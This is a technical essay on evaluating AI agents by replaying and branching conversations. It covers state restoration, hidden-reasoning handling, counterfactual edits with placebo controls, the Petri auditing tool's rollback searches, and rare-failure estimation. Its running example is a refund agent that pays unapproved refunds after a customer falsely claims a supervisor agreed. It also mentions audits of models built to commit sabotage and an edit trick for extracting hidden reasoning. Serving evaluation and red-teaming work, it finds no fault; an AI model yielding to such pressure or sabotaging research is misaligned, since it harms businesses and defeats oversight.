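Replaying a conversation across companies almost always means losing the reasoning. OpenAI and Google encrypt it, Anthropic's servers strip it from older turns, and DeepSeek's interface ignores it if a caller sends it back. In a longer replay, the stored turns have no reasoning, but the new turns do. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting the reasoning from only the first 40% of turns. The share of R1-Distill-14B's sessions that repeated an identical tool call rose from 16.8% to 66.4%, a much larger increase than when they deleted the reasoning from all earlier turns.

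A test meant to predict a product's behaviour should handle history the way the product does. The evaluator should always state which messages the model saw, whether they included earlier reasoning, and what wrote any summary. A stored summary is part of the fixed prefix in replay, but when the conversation is regenerated, the program or model that writes the summaries is part of the system under test, and replacing it can change the failure rate.

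### Choosing a procedure

| Claim | Procedure | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| New conversations fail at a certain rate | Regenerate them from the scenarios | Name the simulated user, try a second one, and check a sample with people. Replaying recent real conversations can forecast failures that show in a single reply. |
| Conversations fail at a certain rate from a given point | Replay that prefix many times | State who wrote the assistant's turns. Restore the tools and data, and check that the original model's replayed failure rate matches its real one. |
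| Changing one turn changes the failure rate | Replay the original and the edited prefix many times each | Keep everything else the same. An edited assistant turn makes the history off-policy, so the model may react to the editing as well as to the content. |
| The model can fail in this way | Keep one sound record of a failure | If the model did not write the earlier turns, the record shows only that it can fail when given that history. |

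## Branching from a saved point and comparing the branches

Suppose an evaluator has a recording in which the refund agent pays two unapproved refunds of $90 just after the customer claims that a supervisor has already agreed. To find out whether the claim caused the failure, the evaluator returns to the moment before the claim and continues the conversation several times with it and several times without it. Each continuation is a branch. The comparison works only if all the branches start from the same state, which includes more than the visible messages.

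### What to save

| Part of the state | What can go wrong in the refund test without it |
|---|---|
| Messages, system prompt and tool descriptions | The agent continues a different conversation. |
| Files and databases | The first $90 refund vanishes from the order, so a second one breaks no rule. |
| Running processes | A payment waiting in a queue disappears, or a program goes on using old data from its memory. |
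| The clock | The branch runs three weeks later, when the headphones are past their return date. |
| Positions of the random-number generators | A payment tool that fails at random fails on different calls. |
| The model's hidden reasoning | The agent loses the reasons for its earlier choices. |
| Conversation state on the provider's servers | Two branches write to the same stored conversation, or the provider deletes it. |

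The simulated user has its own state, which includes its instructions, message history and seed, and usually facts it hasn't revealed yet. An auditor may also have a plan for the rest of the conversation that never appears in the target model's messages.

### Passing hidden reasoning back to the model

Providers of closed models don't release the raw text of a model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the API returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning with each reply, and the caller sends it back unchanged on the next turn. The readable version is a summary written by another model, and many Claude models omit the summary by default. An evaluator who logs only readable text therefore can't restore the reasoning later.

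Older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, don't receive their reasoning from earlier turns because Anthropic's servers strip it. The servers keep the reasoning from all earlier turns for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models.

A recent API change makes edited branches harder to run. According to Anthropic's developer notice *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks whether each block of reasoning comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages that produced it. If the evaluator has edited any of these, the request fails, unless the evaluator has chosen to have the API drop the affected blocks and let the model answer without them. The check applies to every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and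 Haiku 5.5. Anthropic introduced it because people could edit a conversation to make Claude print its hidden reasoning, and then train other models on it.

This can bias a comparison between branches. Suppose the evaluator edits the customer's message at turn 3, keeps the agent's recorded replies up to turn 7, and generates new replies from turn 8. The edited branch loses the reasoning from turns 3 to 7, while the unedited branch keeps it. The difference between the branches then reflects both the edit and the missing reasoning, and missing reasoning had a very large effect on one of the open models described above.

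One solution is to regenerate everything after the edit, so there is no later reasoning to lose. Another is to remove the same reasoning blocks from the unedited branch, which makes the comparison fair but tests the agent in a condition its customers never encounter. Anthropic allows callers to omit old reasoning between turns but not in the middle of a series of tool calls, so branching is easiest at a customer's message.

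When an evaluator edits one of the agent's own replies, the reasoning behind the original reply still comes just before the new text. The agent may behave oddly if it sees its own plan to pay $90 followed by a refusal it never planned. The evaluator can leave the original reasoning out of both branches. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject requests that end with a half-written reply, so a branch has to start at the beginning of a reply.

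Reasoning may not transfer to another evaluator either. According to Anthropic's documentation, reasoning from four recent models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2) can be reused only by the original account and any accounts linked to it. If another account sends the reasoning back, the request still succeeds, but the model answers without it, and only a list in the response shows what is missing.

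OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, describes two ways to keep reasoning between turns. The caller can refer to an earlier response stored on OpenAI's servers, or request the encrypted reasoning and send it back with the other items. Either way, OpenAI's system ignores reasoning it treats as irrelevant, so the evaluator's own log doesn't show exactly what the model received.

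Storing conversation state on the provider's servers is convenient but risky for branching. OpenAI lets callers add messages to a stored conversation, and if two branches add to the same one, each will contain the other's messages. Stored responses may also be hard to move or keep. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reported that the API would not return the encrypted reasoning for a stored response, which prevented conversations from resuming after 30 days. OpenAI's reference page *Input Items* lists that reasoning among the fields a caller can request, so the restriction may no longer apply. An evaluator can check by saving and resuming a test conversation before the evaluation starts.

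### Restoring a copy or repeating the actions

Evaluators can return an environment to an earlier point by restoring a snapshot or by re-execution. A snapshot is a saved copy of the environment, often of the whole container (the isolated package of software in which the agent works). Re-execution starts from a fresh environment and reruns the recorded tool calls in order, without the model.

A snapshot takes about as long to restore at turn 50 as at turn 5, and it keeps existing timestamps and order numbers. However, it can leave something out without anyone noticing. A copy of the files, for example, doesn't include what running programs have in memory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe a case in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They copied the saved database files back into place, but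 the software kept using the databases in its memory and gave no error. They noticed only because they compared hashes, short codes that are computed from the data and change when it changes. After they cleared the old databases from memory, all 25 restored copies matched.

Re-execution rebuilds the running programs as well as the files, and it advances the random-number generators to the right positions, because the same calls use up the same random numbers. But it takes longer as the conversation grows, and the environment has to be deterministic. If the shop's software gives each new ticket a random number, a recorded command to close ticket 4417 will fail if the same ticket is numbered 8023 this time. Re-execution also repeats every payment and email, so it is safe only with simulated tools.

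The evaluator has to check the results of the repeated actions as well as the actions themselves. Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticise a study by Min and colleagues on this point. Min and colleagues rebuilt AppWorld states at 590 points and checked each with a hash of the task and the recorded commands. Two rebuilds from the same commands always have the same hash, even if they end in different states. Nobody has shown that any of the 590 ended in a different state, and AppWorld behaved deterministically in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own small tests. A better check is to compare each tool result with the recording, character by character, and stop if one differs.

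### Identical copies that differ from the original run

Even a hash of the reached state can miss something that matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this with AgentCE-Bench, a test environment for agents in which tools can be set to fail at random. A fixed script, rather than a language model, made the tool calls and retried any that failed, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment.

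They saved 24 states partway through a task and let the original run continue. They then restored five copies of each state, all with identical hashes, and started each copy with the same seed as the original. The five copies agreed with one another for all 24 states, but they differed from the original run for 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

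The cause was that the snapshot did not record the run's position in the sequence of random numbers. By the time of the snapshot, the original run had used some of the numbers, perhaps the first 30, and its next tool call used the 31st. Every restored copy started again at the first number, so the copies agreed with each other even when they differed from the original run. Two unrelated random sequences would have produced different runs in about 45% and 84% of states, so using the right seed without the right position helped little or not at all.

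When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position, all 24 restored states matched the original run at both failure rates. States rebuilt by re-execution also matched it.

The usual check, restoring several copies and comparing them, would have passed all of these faulty snapshots. The hash detected all 45 small changes that the researchers deliberately made, but it covers only what the snapshot contains, so it can't detect that something is missing.

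The final score did not change in any of the 24 states, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. A language model might react differently to a failed payment, for instance by apologising or trying another tool, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment therefore shows that a common check can miss an error, but it does not show that the error changes safety verdicts.

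### Replay certificates

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who draws conclusions from branches should report a replay certificate, which is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run. The reference can be the original run or one rebuilt by re-execution, but not another restored copy. For the refund test, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Write a fixed script of tool calls, such as looking up the order, paying $10 and reading the order again.
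2. Save the state partway through a conversation, then run the script in the original environment.
3. Restore the state and run the same script in the copy.
4. Compare every tool result and the final database.
5. Repeat this for many saved states, and report how many agreed.

The evaluator should set the required rate before measuring it. A certificate covers only what the script uses, so a script that never sends an email doesn't test the email tool. The number of states also matters, because even if none of 24 randomly chosen states differs, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 14%.

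How closely a restored run must match the reference run depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. A claim about one run, such as "this conversation would have passed if the customer had not mentioned a supervisor", requires exact replay, which means that the restored run repeats the reference step by step. For a claim about a failure rate, it is enough that restored runs have the same distribution of outcomes as uninterrupted ones.

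Exact replay is often impossible with a hosted model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent three unchanged requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four model calls they could compare reproduced the original reply. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls reproduced it. An evaluator can still require results from the tools and databases to match exactly, while requiring the model's replies to match only in distribution.

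To check the distributions, the evaluator could save 400 refund conversations at turn 6, then continue each original and a restored copy of it. Suppose 12% of the originals and 11% of the copies fail, and the evaluator decided beforehand that a difference of up to 5 percentage points would not matter. If we treat the two sets as independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2.7 to 4.7 points, just inside the limit.

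Exact replay requires each copy to resume at the saved position in the random number sequence, but estimating a failure rate requires each branch to have its own new random numbers, like any other repeat of a scenario.

### Measuring what one turn changed

With a reliable saved state, the evaluator can estimate the effect of a single turn. One set of branches contains the edit. The other is the unedited-replay control, in which nothing changes and the model simply generates the continuation again. If $F_i$ is 1 when branch $i$ fails and 0 when it passes, and each set has $n$ branches, the estimated effect is

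$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i^{\text{edited}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i^{\text{unedited}}$$

The evaluator has to restore both sets of branches with the same software, so that any fault in it affects them equally. Suppose 15 of 50 branches fail with the supervisor claim and 5 of 50 fail without it. Removing the claim then lowers the failure rate by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 35 points. With five branches in each set, the same rates would give an interval of nearly ±50 points. The result applies only to this prefix, however many branches the evaluator runs.

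In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) skipped the control and compared the edited branches with the recording. They used the piece-by-piece conversations developed by Laban and Hayashi, with five models at temperature 0. Their method, Turn Surgery, replaces one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." It keeps everything before that reply, resends the recorded user messages, and has the model rewrite all its later replies. They did this separately for each reply before the last one.

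They applied it to 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task in one message. In 151 of them (63.7%), at least one edit improved the final score. The average gain over the recorded run was 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The 63.7% figure counts every conversation in which at least one of about six edits helped, so chance could account for much of it. If each rerun had a 15% chance of scoring better by luck, about 62% of conversations would have at least one "helpful" edit even if editing did nothing. Li and colleagues found that 31.5% of individual edits helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made the result worse.

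The unedited-replay control covered 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. The average gain from editing was 0.085 over new, unedited continuations, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.154. Of 219 edits, 57 gave a better result than the control, 35 gave a worse one and 127 made no difference. If editing had no effect, gains and losses should be about equally common, so many of the 57 gains may be chance, but probably not all. The 0.148 and the 0.085 come from different sets of conversations, so the gap between them doesn't show how much of the larger figure came from rerunning alone.

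Individual effects were not very stable. Li and colleagues took 60 conversations, picked the edit with the largest effect in each, and ran it twice more. Only 43 of the 60 (71.7%) stayed in the same class (better, worse or unchanged) across all three runs, even at temperature 0. The largest effects tend to be partly due to chance, so some would have shrunk anyway. An evaluator who wants to identify the turn that caused a failure therefore needs repeated runs for that turn.

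Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, recommends measuring how much results differ between unedited replays and not reporting any effect smaller than that difference. For the refund agent, the evaluator could run two sets of unedited branches. If their failure rates differ by 6 points, a 4-point effect from an edit would be too small to report.

### Why failed runs seem to improve

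The control matters most when the evaluator starts from failed runs, as people usually do when they want to explain failures. Suppose the refund agent fails 40% of the time in a scenario. The evaluator runs it 100 times, keeps the 40 failures and reruns each from the start with no changes. About 24 of them pass. The success rate for these cases has risen from 0% to 60% even though the agent is the same, because the evaluator kept only runs that had failed by chance, and each rerun has the usual 60% chance of passing.

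Now suppose an edit does lower the failure rate, from 40% to 30%, so that about 28 of the 40 pass. The edit seems to raise the pass rate by 70 percentage points when compared with the recordings, but by only 10, the correct figure, when compared with the unedited reruns.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much testing only failed conversations can exaggerate a gain. They replaced all of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." and had it regenerate only the final reply, this time including conversations that had succeeded. On tasks scored as pass or fail, 303 of 595 failed conversations (50.9%) now passed, but 195 of 1,329 successful ones (14.7%) now failed. The success rate over all 1,924 conversations rose by about 5.6 points, whereas the failures alone would have suggested a gain of about 51 points.

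Apart from chance, another possible explanation is that the edit helps conversations that contain a bad reply and harms those that contain a useful one. On the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, all selected for poor results, the average score was 0.358 higher with the same edit than in an unedited replay. Editing a selected failure can therefore have a large effect, but a control is needed to distinguish that effect from chance.

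### The paired placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this control into a benchmark for models that diagnose failures. The setting resembles the refund test. Agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails in the simulated back office of an online shop. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. The software rebuilds the state before that step by re-executing the earlier steps, checking that every tool result matches the recording exactly. It then carries out the new action, and the original agent continues alone from there in five separate runs.

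The benchmark subtracts a paired placebo, in which the agent's original action is repeated at the same step and the agent again continues five times. If $Y_j(t,a)$ is 1 when continuation $j$ succeeds after action $a$ at step $t$, the score for replacing the original action $a_t$ with $a'$ is

$$\hat\rho(t,a')=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t)$$

To see how often agents recover without help, Canale and Soulis picked random steps in 62 failed runs and repeated the original action there. The agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. With the placebo subtracted, the score was −0.6 points, so the correction worked. It can also change how the diagnosing models compare. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same raw success rate, at 53.5% and 53.2%, but scored 48.4 and 42.3 points after the subtraction. (None of the differences among the 13 models was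 statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.)

The placebo, which repeats the agent's original action, has to be at the same step as the correction because its success rate can vary between steps. In one run, the agent sent the customer an email that failed the benchmark's check. Repeating the original action led to success in none of five continuations from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. Nine models proposed a different email at step 43. Seven of these emails led to success in all five continuations, and the other two in four of five. Another model proposed a different refund at step 42, which never led to success and so scored 60 points below the placebo at that step.

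Scores for a single run are rough, because the difference between two sets of five continuations can have a standard error of over 30 points. The benchmark's averages over 62 runs are more precise, with 95% intervals of about ±10 points.

Canale and Soulis also left out failures that the agent often avoided on a second try. They repeated the original action at the first irreversible step, such as a refund, and kept a failure only if at most one of five continuations succeeded. This makes diagnoses easier to score, but it limits the results to failures that usually recur. If a refund agent broke the rule in one conversation out of 20, this filter would almost always exclude those failures, though safety evaluators care about them too.

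A correction can work at a step other than the one where the failure began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, the evaluator can prevent the wrong payment by changing the action at either step. A successful branch therefore shows that the change works, but not that the original action was the only cause.

### What else can be changed

Text is not the only thing an evaluator can edit. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, lists five operations, each followed by letting the agent continue:

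- draw the agent's reply again, with nothing else changed
- force a particular reply or tool call
- replace the result of a tool
- edit the history that the agent sees
- switch to a different model from that step on

In the refund test, an evaluator could branch by regenerating the reply to the supervisor claim, making the agent open a ticket, showing it a database record with a manager's approval, deleting the claim, or handing the rest of the conversation to a newer model.

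The unedited-replay control in Turn Surgery keeps the reply under study and generates only what comes after it, so the edited text is compared with what the agent actually wrote. If the evaluator resamples the reply too, the comparison is with what the agent would typically write. Evaluators should state which baseline they used.

Shah uses the first operation to search for the step that caused a failure. The software redraws each step in turn and measures how much less often the run fails. But redrawing an early step also redraws all the later ones. If the agent's greeting has no influence but its fifth reply decides the outcome, redrawing the greeting will still prevent many failures, because the fifth reply is redrawn too. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference, since the outcome is settled after that point.

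Mahale analysed this problem in an artificial chain of four steps, where the true causes were known. An early step with no influence and the decisive step had exactly the same measured effect on every run, so running more branches could not separate them. Mahale's alternative is to reuse the original run's random numbers for all the later steps, which gives a step with no influence a measured effect of exactly zero. But a zero from a single run doesn't prove that a step had no influence, because in about one run in ten the decisive step's direct effect and its effect through a later step cancelled out.

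The two methods identified different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Shah's method found the tool call that carried out the decision, and Mahale's found the earlier search whose result the tool call followed. These are answers to different questions, so an evaluator who reports "the cause" has to say which one they mean. Both methods have been tested only on artificial examples, and Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools. An evaluator who already has a specific edit to test doesn't need either method, since the later steps are resampled in both the edited and unedited branches.

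Some failures happen only when two steps combine. The refund agent breaks the $100 limit only because it pays $90 twice. Preventing either payment prevents the failure, so each one seems fully responsible, and the two effects add up to twice the total. Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps being kept or redrawn. In an artificial test with two equally responsible steps, the steps received 0.44 and 0.45, each about half the correct total of 0.91.

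### When the rest of the conversation no longer fits

Editing the conversation history doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions in the environment. Suppose the agent issued a $90 refund at turn 4, and the evaluator rewrites that turn as a refusal. The refund is still in the database, so the agent may later find a refund that it refused in the edited conversation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that a branch like this measures the effect of changing what the agent is told while the facts stay the same. To measure the full effect of the refund, the evaluator has to branch before it, so that both the messages and the database change.

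Recorded user messages cause a similar problem. In Turn Surgery, the user sends the same words whatever the model writes. Li and colleagues therefore limit their results to the recorded messages and say these results don't include how users would adapt. In the refund test, the evaluator might replace the agent's "I can put this right for you today" with "A manager has to approve this." If the next recorded message is "You promised to fix this today!", the customer is holding the agent to a promise it never made. The agent may correct the customer or give in, but neither reaction shows what would have happened if it had been careful from the start.

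Alternatively, a simulated user can write new messages in both sets of branches, starting from its own saved state. This includes the user's reaction to the edit, but it adds random variation, so the evaluator needs more branches. The result also depends on how realistic the simulated user is. Recorded messages are good enough when the evaluator regenerates only the next reply, or when the user's later messages would make sense after either version.

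For longer continuations, some prefixes are worth running with both the recorded customer messages and a simulated customer. Suppose the careful reply lowers the failure rate by 8 points with the recorded messages and by 20 points with a simulated customer who can respond to it. If each figure has its own unedited-replay control and the gap is too large to be chance, much of the benefit probably comes from how the customer responds to the careful reply, such as by no longer insisting on a promise.

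## Searching a conversation tree without misstating the failure rate

In the comparisons above, the evaluator already knew which turn to change, but an auditor can also return to earlier points in a conversation to search for unknown failures. In the refund test, an auditor playing the customer might claim that a supervisor has agreed to the payment. If the agent offers to open a ticket instead of paying, the auditor returns to the point before the claim and tries a different message. If that doesn't produce a failure either, it goes back again. The conversations form a tree, with a fork at each point the auditor returned to.

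Searching a conversation tree can find failures much faster than running one scenario over and over. But the auditor keeps trying until something goes wrong, so the share of audits that contain a failure can be many times the share of ordinary conversations that do.

### How Petri searches

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 scenarios, called "seed instructions" (unrelated to random-number seeds). Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Version 3.0, also from 2026, split the auditor and the target model into separate components. Anthropic handed the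 project over with that version to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that no AI company would control it.

Each audit starts from a short scenario. In one built-in scenario, the auditor plays a user near the start of a manic episode and tries to get the target model to support destructive plans. The auditor's instructions are to roll back "liberally" when the target "declines or is lukewarm". According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor writes the system prompt, declares any tools the scenario needs, sends the first message, and chooses each later message after reading the target's reply. The auditor also makes up the tools' results, so no real code runs. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the default limit is 30 turns, and rollback is on unless the evaluator disables it.

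A rollback resets the target model's message history to an earlier point. This is enough when the tools are simulated, but with real tools the evaluator also has to restore files and databases. After a rollback, the target keeps no trace of the abandoned branch, but the auditor still has a full record of it. The second branch is therefore not a repeat of the first, because the auditor writes its next message with access to what has already failed.

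Suppose the user in the manic-episode scenario wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night, and the target model urges caution. The documentation suggests that the auditor could roll back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. The target model is more likely to help with this request, but helping is also more reasonable because the clearest warning sign is gone. So some of the "failures" found this way may be acceptable answers to a milder request.

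### What the judge sees and what the scores mean

The judge reads every branch, including the abandoned ones, as one flattened timeline with the forks marked. It then scores the whole audit from 1 to 10 on each of up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy or concerning behaviour. In an audit with ten branches, the target model has ten chances to do something that raises the score.

Reading all the branches together can also lead the judge to penalize the target model for ignoring something that was never in its history. In the documentation's sample verdict for the manic-episode scenario, the target model helped "despite flags in the original user message". If the auditor had rolled back past that message, the flags were no longer in the target model's history when it helped. An evaluator should check high scores by reading only the branch in question, from its beginning.

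Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models tested in the same way. *Petri 2.0* explains that the absolute values depend on how many scenarios could plausibly bring out a behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. If half the scenarios could lead the model to flatter the user, its average sycophancy score will be higher than if only a tenth could.

A comparison also needs the same scenarios, auditor, judge, scoring rubric and software version on both sides. *Petri 2.0* shows how a change to the test can look like a change in the models. After Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because the opportunities for such actions now came later and among more mundane material, and some models missed or ignored them.

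Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises first checking whether each audit worked (for example, whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario and didn't get stuck in a loop), and dropping or rerunning the audits that didn't. This is sensible, but it can bias a comparison between models. If one model gives the same refusal every time, the judge may mark more of its audits as loops, and dropping those removes some of its safest conversations. The evaluator should report how many audits were dropped for each model and whether including them changes the result.

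*Petri 2.0* tested each model on 181 scenarios, once with each of two auditors, and had three judges score each of the 362 transcripts. The resulting 1,086 scores per model come from only two conversations per scenario, which is enough to compare models across many situations but not to estimate how often a model fails in any one of them. To measure a single behaviour reproducibly, Meridian Labs recommends *Petri Bloom*, a companion tool that generates scenarios from a description of the behaviour and then uses Petri's auditor and judge.

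### How a search budget changes the reported rate

If the refund agent breaks the rule in 5% of independent tries, an audit that allows ten tries finds at least one failure with probability $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The table shows the same calculation for other failure rates and numbers of tries.

| Failure rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 30 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
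| 5% | 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

With one try, an agent that fails 20% of the time looks four times as bad as one that fails 5% of the time. With 100 tries, the two look almost the same.

A set of audits could support three different claims about the refund agent:

- The agent can break the rule. One sound record is still enough, however long the search took.
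- A particular auditor gets the agent to break the rule within ten tries in 40% of audits. This describes how well the agent holds up against a persistent opponent, and it means little unless the report names the auditor and the budget.
- The agent breaks the rule in a certain share of conversations with customers. The search doesn't measure this, because few customers try ten approaches or can take back a message that didn't work.

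A search that finds nothing doesn't show that the failure is impossible. Anthropic tested its audit process on three models designed to commit sabotage, and the automated auditor alone identified only one. A person found the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

Research on attacks, including methods that search a tree of conversations, usually reports success within a budget of attempts. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) note in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* that such papers commonly count a scenario as a success if any of several trials produces a harmful response. A model with a reported "attack success rate" of 40% may therefore resist 95% of individual attempts.

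Readers can't reliably convert such a figure back into a rate per try. If 40% of audits with ten tries find a failure, the average rate per try could be as low as 5% if all scenarios are equally risky, or as high as 40% if the agent always fails in 40% of the scenarios and never in the rest. To report that rate, the evaluator has to record the result of each try.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much the sampling budget matters. They gave five open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once with greedy decoding. With 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 1.6% and 63.9%. Llama looked safer than Qwen with fewer than 1,000 samples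 per request but less safe with 10,000, so the budget can also change the ranking.

Judge errors probably account for some of this increase, since a search collects the judge's mistakes along with the model's. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests will get at least one false positive in 10,000 samples. The same error rate would go unnoticed in a test with one answer per request. Someone therefore has to check the failures that a long search finds, even if the judge is reliable enough for ordinary tests.

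### Counting branches

Dividing the failed branches in a search by all its branches can misstate the failure rate. For example, suppose each branch has a 5% chance of failure and the auditor stops at the first failure or after ten branches. Averaging the share of failed branches across many searches gives about 13%, because a search that fails on its first branch counts as 100%. Dividing total failures by total branches across all the searches gives the correct 5%.

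The pooled figure is right only if all the tries are alike, and in an adaptive search they aren't. The auditor uses what it learned from its first four messages to write the fifth. It also abandons branches that look unpromising, so many branches counted as passes ended before the agent had a full chance to fail.

Caching can cause a less obvious error. To save money, evaluation software can store each reply and reuse it when the same request is repeated. If an auditor kept rolling back and sent the same message ten times, a simple cache would return the first reply every time, so the ten tries would contain only one sample. Petri's cache, which Meridian Labs added in version 3.0.6, avoids this by storing the replies for each branch separately. It should still be off when the evaluator repeats an audit to get new samples.

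### Adaptive auditors give models different tests

Suppose an auditor tests two refund agents. Agent B accepts the supervisor claim at once, so its audit ends after one message. Agent A rejects it, so the auditor tries nine more approaches, and the last one works. Both audits found a failure, but A passed nine tests, eight of which B never took.

If both audits have the same budget, they can still show which agent holds out longer against this auditor. They can't show which agent is more likely to fail when a customer sends a given message, because that requires testing both agents on the same messages.

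One way to compare two agents on the failures a search found is to cut each conversation just before the failing reply and have both agents continue from there many times. As in any replay that compares two agents, the conversations should come from both. Results should be reported separately for each agent's conversations, because the search selected them for that agent's failures and they will tend to make it look worse.

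### Rerunning the failures that a search found

Replaying found conversations also shows how repeatable each failure is. Suppose a search of the refund agent finds 40 failures, and the evaluator regenerates the failing reply 20 times for each. In 12 conversations, the agent breaks the rule in more than half of the replays. In the other 28, it does so once or never. A customer could reliably exploit the weakness behind the first 12, while the other 28 are rare failures that the search happened to catch. Developers would probably want to fix the 12 repeatable failures first.

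The original failure must not count as one of the 20 replays, because it's the reason the conversation is in the set. Likewise, when an auditor picks its most effective message, the runs used to pick it must not count toward that message's failure rate. Suppose the auditor tries ten different messages five times each, and each has a 10% chance of causing a failure. More than half the time, at least one message will cause two or more failures in its five tries, for an apparent failure rate of 40% or higher. New runs of that message would fail about 10% of the time.

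Repeatability, like any failure rate measured from a fixed prefix, doesn't measure how often customers would reach that point. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs.

### Multilevel splitting

Some search methods concentrate on conversations that seem likely to lead to a failure, as an auditor does, but still give a valid estimate of the failure rate because they keep track of how unusual those conversations are.

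Multilevel splitting is a standard method for simulating rare events. It breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. If every failure has to pass through stages $E_1$ and $E_2$ before the final failure $E_3$, then

$$P(E_3)=P(E_1)\,P(E_2\mid E_1)\,P(E_3\mid E_2)$$

For the refund agent, the first stage could be a promise to pay without approval, the second an unapproved payment of $90, and the third another payment that takes the total over $100. The method then works as follows:

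1. Run 200 conversations from the scenario and save each one at the moment it reaches the first stage. Suppose 20 do.
2. Draw 200 starting points at random from these 20, with repeats, and continue each with new random numbers. Suppose 30 reach the second stage.
3. Draw 200 starting points from these 30 in the same way. Suppose 10 reach the final failure.

The estimate is

$$\frac{20}{200}\times\frac{30}{200}\times\frac{10}{200}=0.1\times0.15\times0.05=0.00075$$

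or about one conversation in 1,300. The final 10 out of 200 is not the failure rate, since those conversations started just after an improper payment.

Running 600 ordinary conversations instead would produce no failures about 64% of the time. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) explains that the number of ordinary samples needed for a relative error $\epsilon$ is proportional to $(1-p)/(\epsilon^2p)$, so it rises steeply as the failure probability $p$ falls. If all the runs within each stage were independent, the splitting estimate would have a standard error of about 41% of its value. Matching that precision would take about 7,900 ordinary conversations.

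But the second-stage runs aren't independent, because about ten of them start from each saved conversation. Suppose two of the 20 saved conversations, in which the agent made an unusually firm promise, produced 27 of the 30 passes. The estimate then depends almost entirely on those two conversations, and another set of 200 openings might have contained none like them, or five. The true error is then well above 41%. The evaluator should count how many first-stage conversations the final failures came from, and repeat the procedure from the beginning several times to see how much the estimate varies.

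The method also assumes that every failure passes through every stage. If an agent pays $180 without first promising anything, the failure isn't counted and the estimate is too low. Defining the first stage as "promised or paid" would include that conversation, and the second stage would need a similar change to include payments above $90. The saved states also have to be complete, and the evaluator has to draw the starting points at random. The simulated customer has to behave as it would in an uninterrupted conversation, without information from other branches. Petri's auditor doesn't meet this last condition because it retains its earlier attempts, so its branches can't be used to estimate the stage probabilities.

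The stages can also be rising thresholds on a severity score, as in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). Adaptive splitting sets each threshold from the scores just observed. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that this gives the right answer on average in the idealised case. Their own version samples from an approximate model of the network's internal activations, so that guarantee holds only as far as the approximation is accurate. They tested it on models with one to four layers, which is little evidence of how well it would work for an agent.

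### Splitting with weights

Another form of splitting doesn't need stages that every failure must pass through. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many copies of a reply with equal weights that add up to 1. After every few tokens, the software groups the partial replies by how likely they seem to end badly. It then resamples each group so that all groups have about the same number of copies, and divides each group's total weight equally among its copies. A group of 4 partial replies with a total weight of 0.02 might become 40 copies that weigh 0.0005 each. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the completed replies that are harmful.

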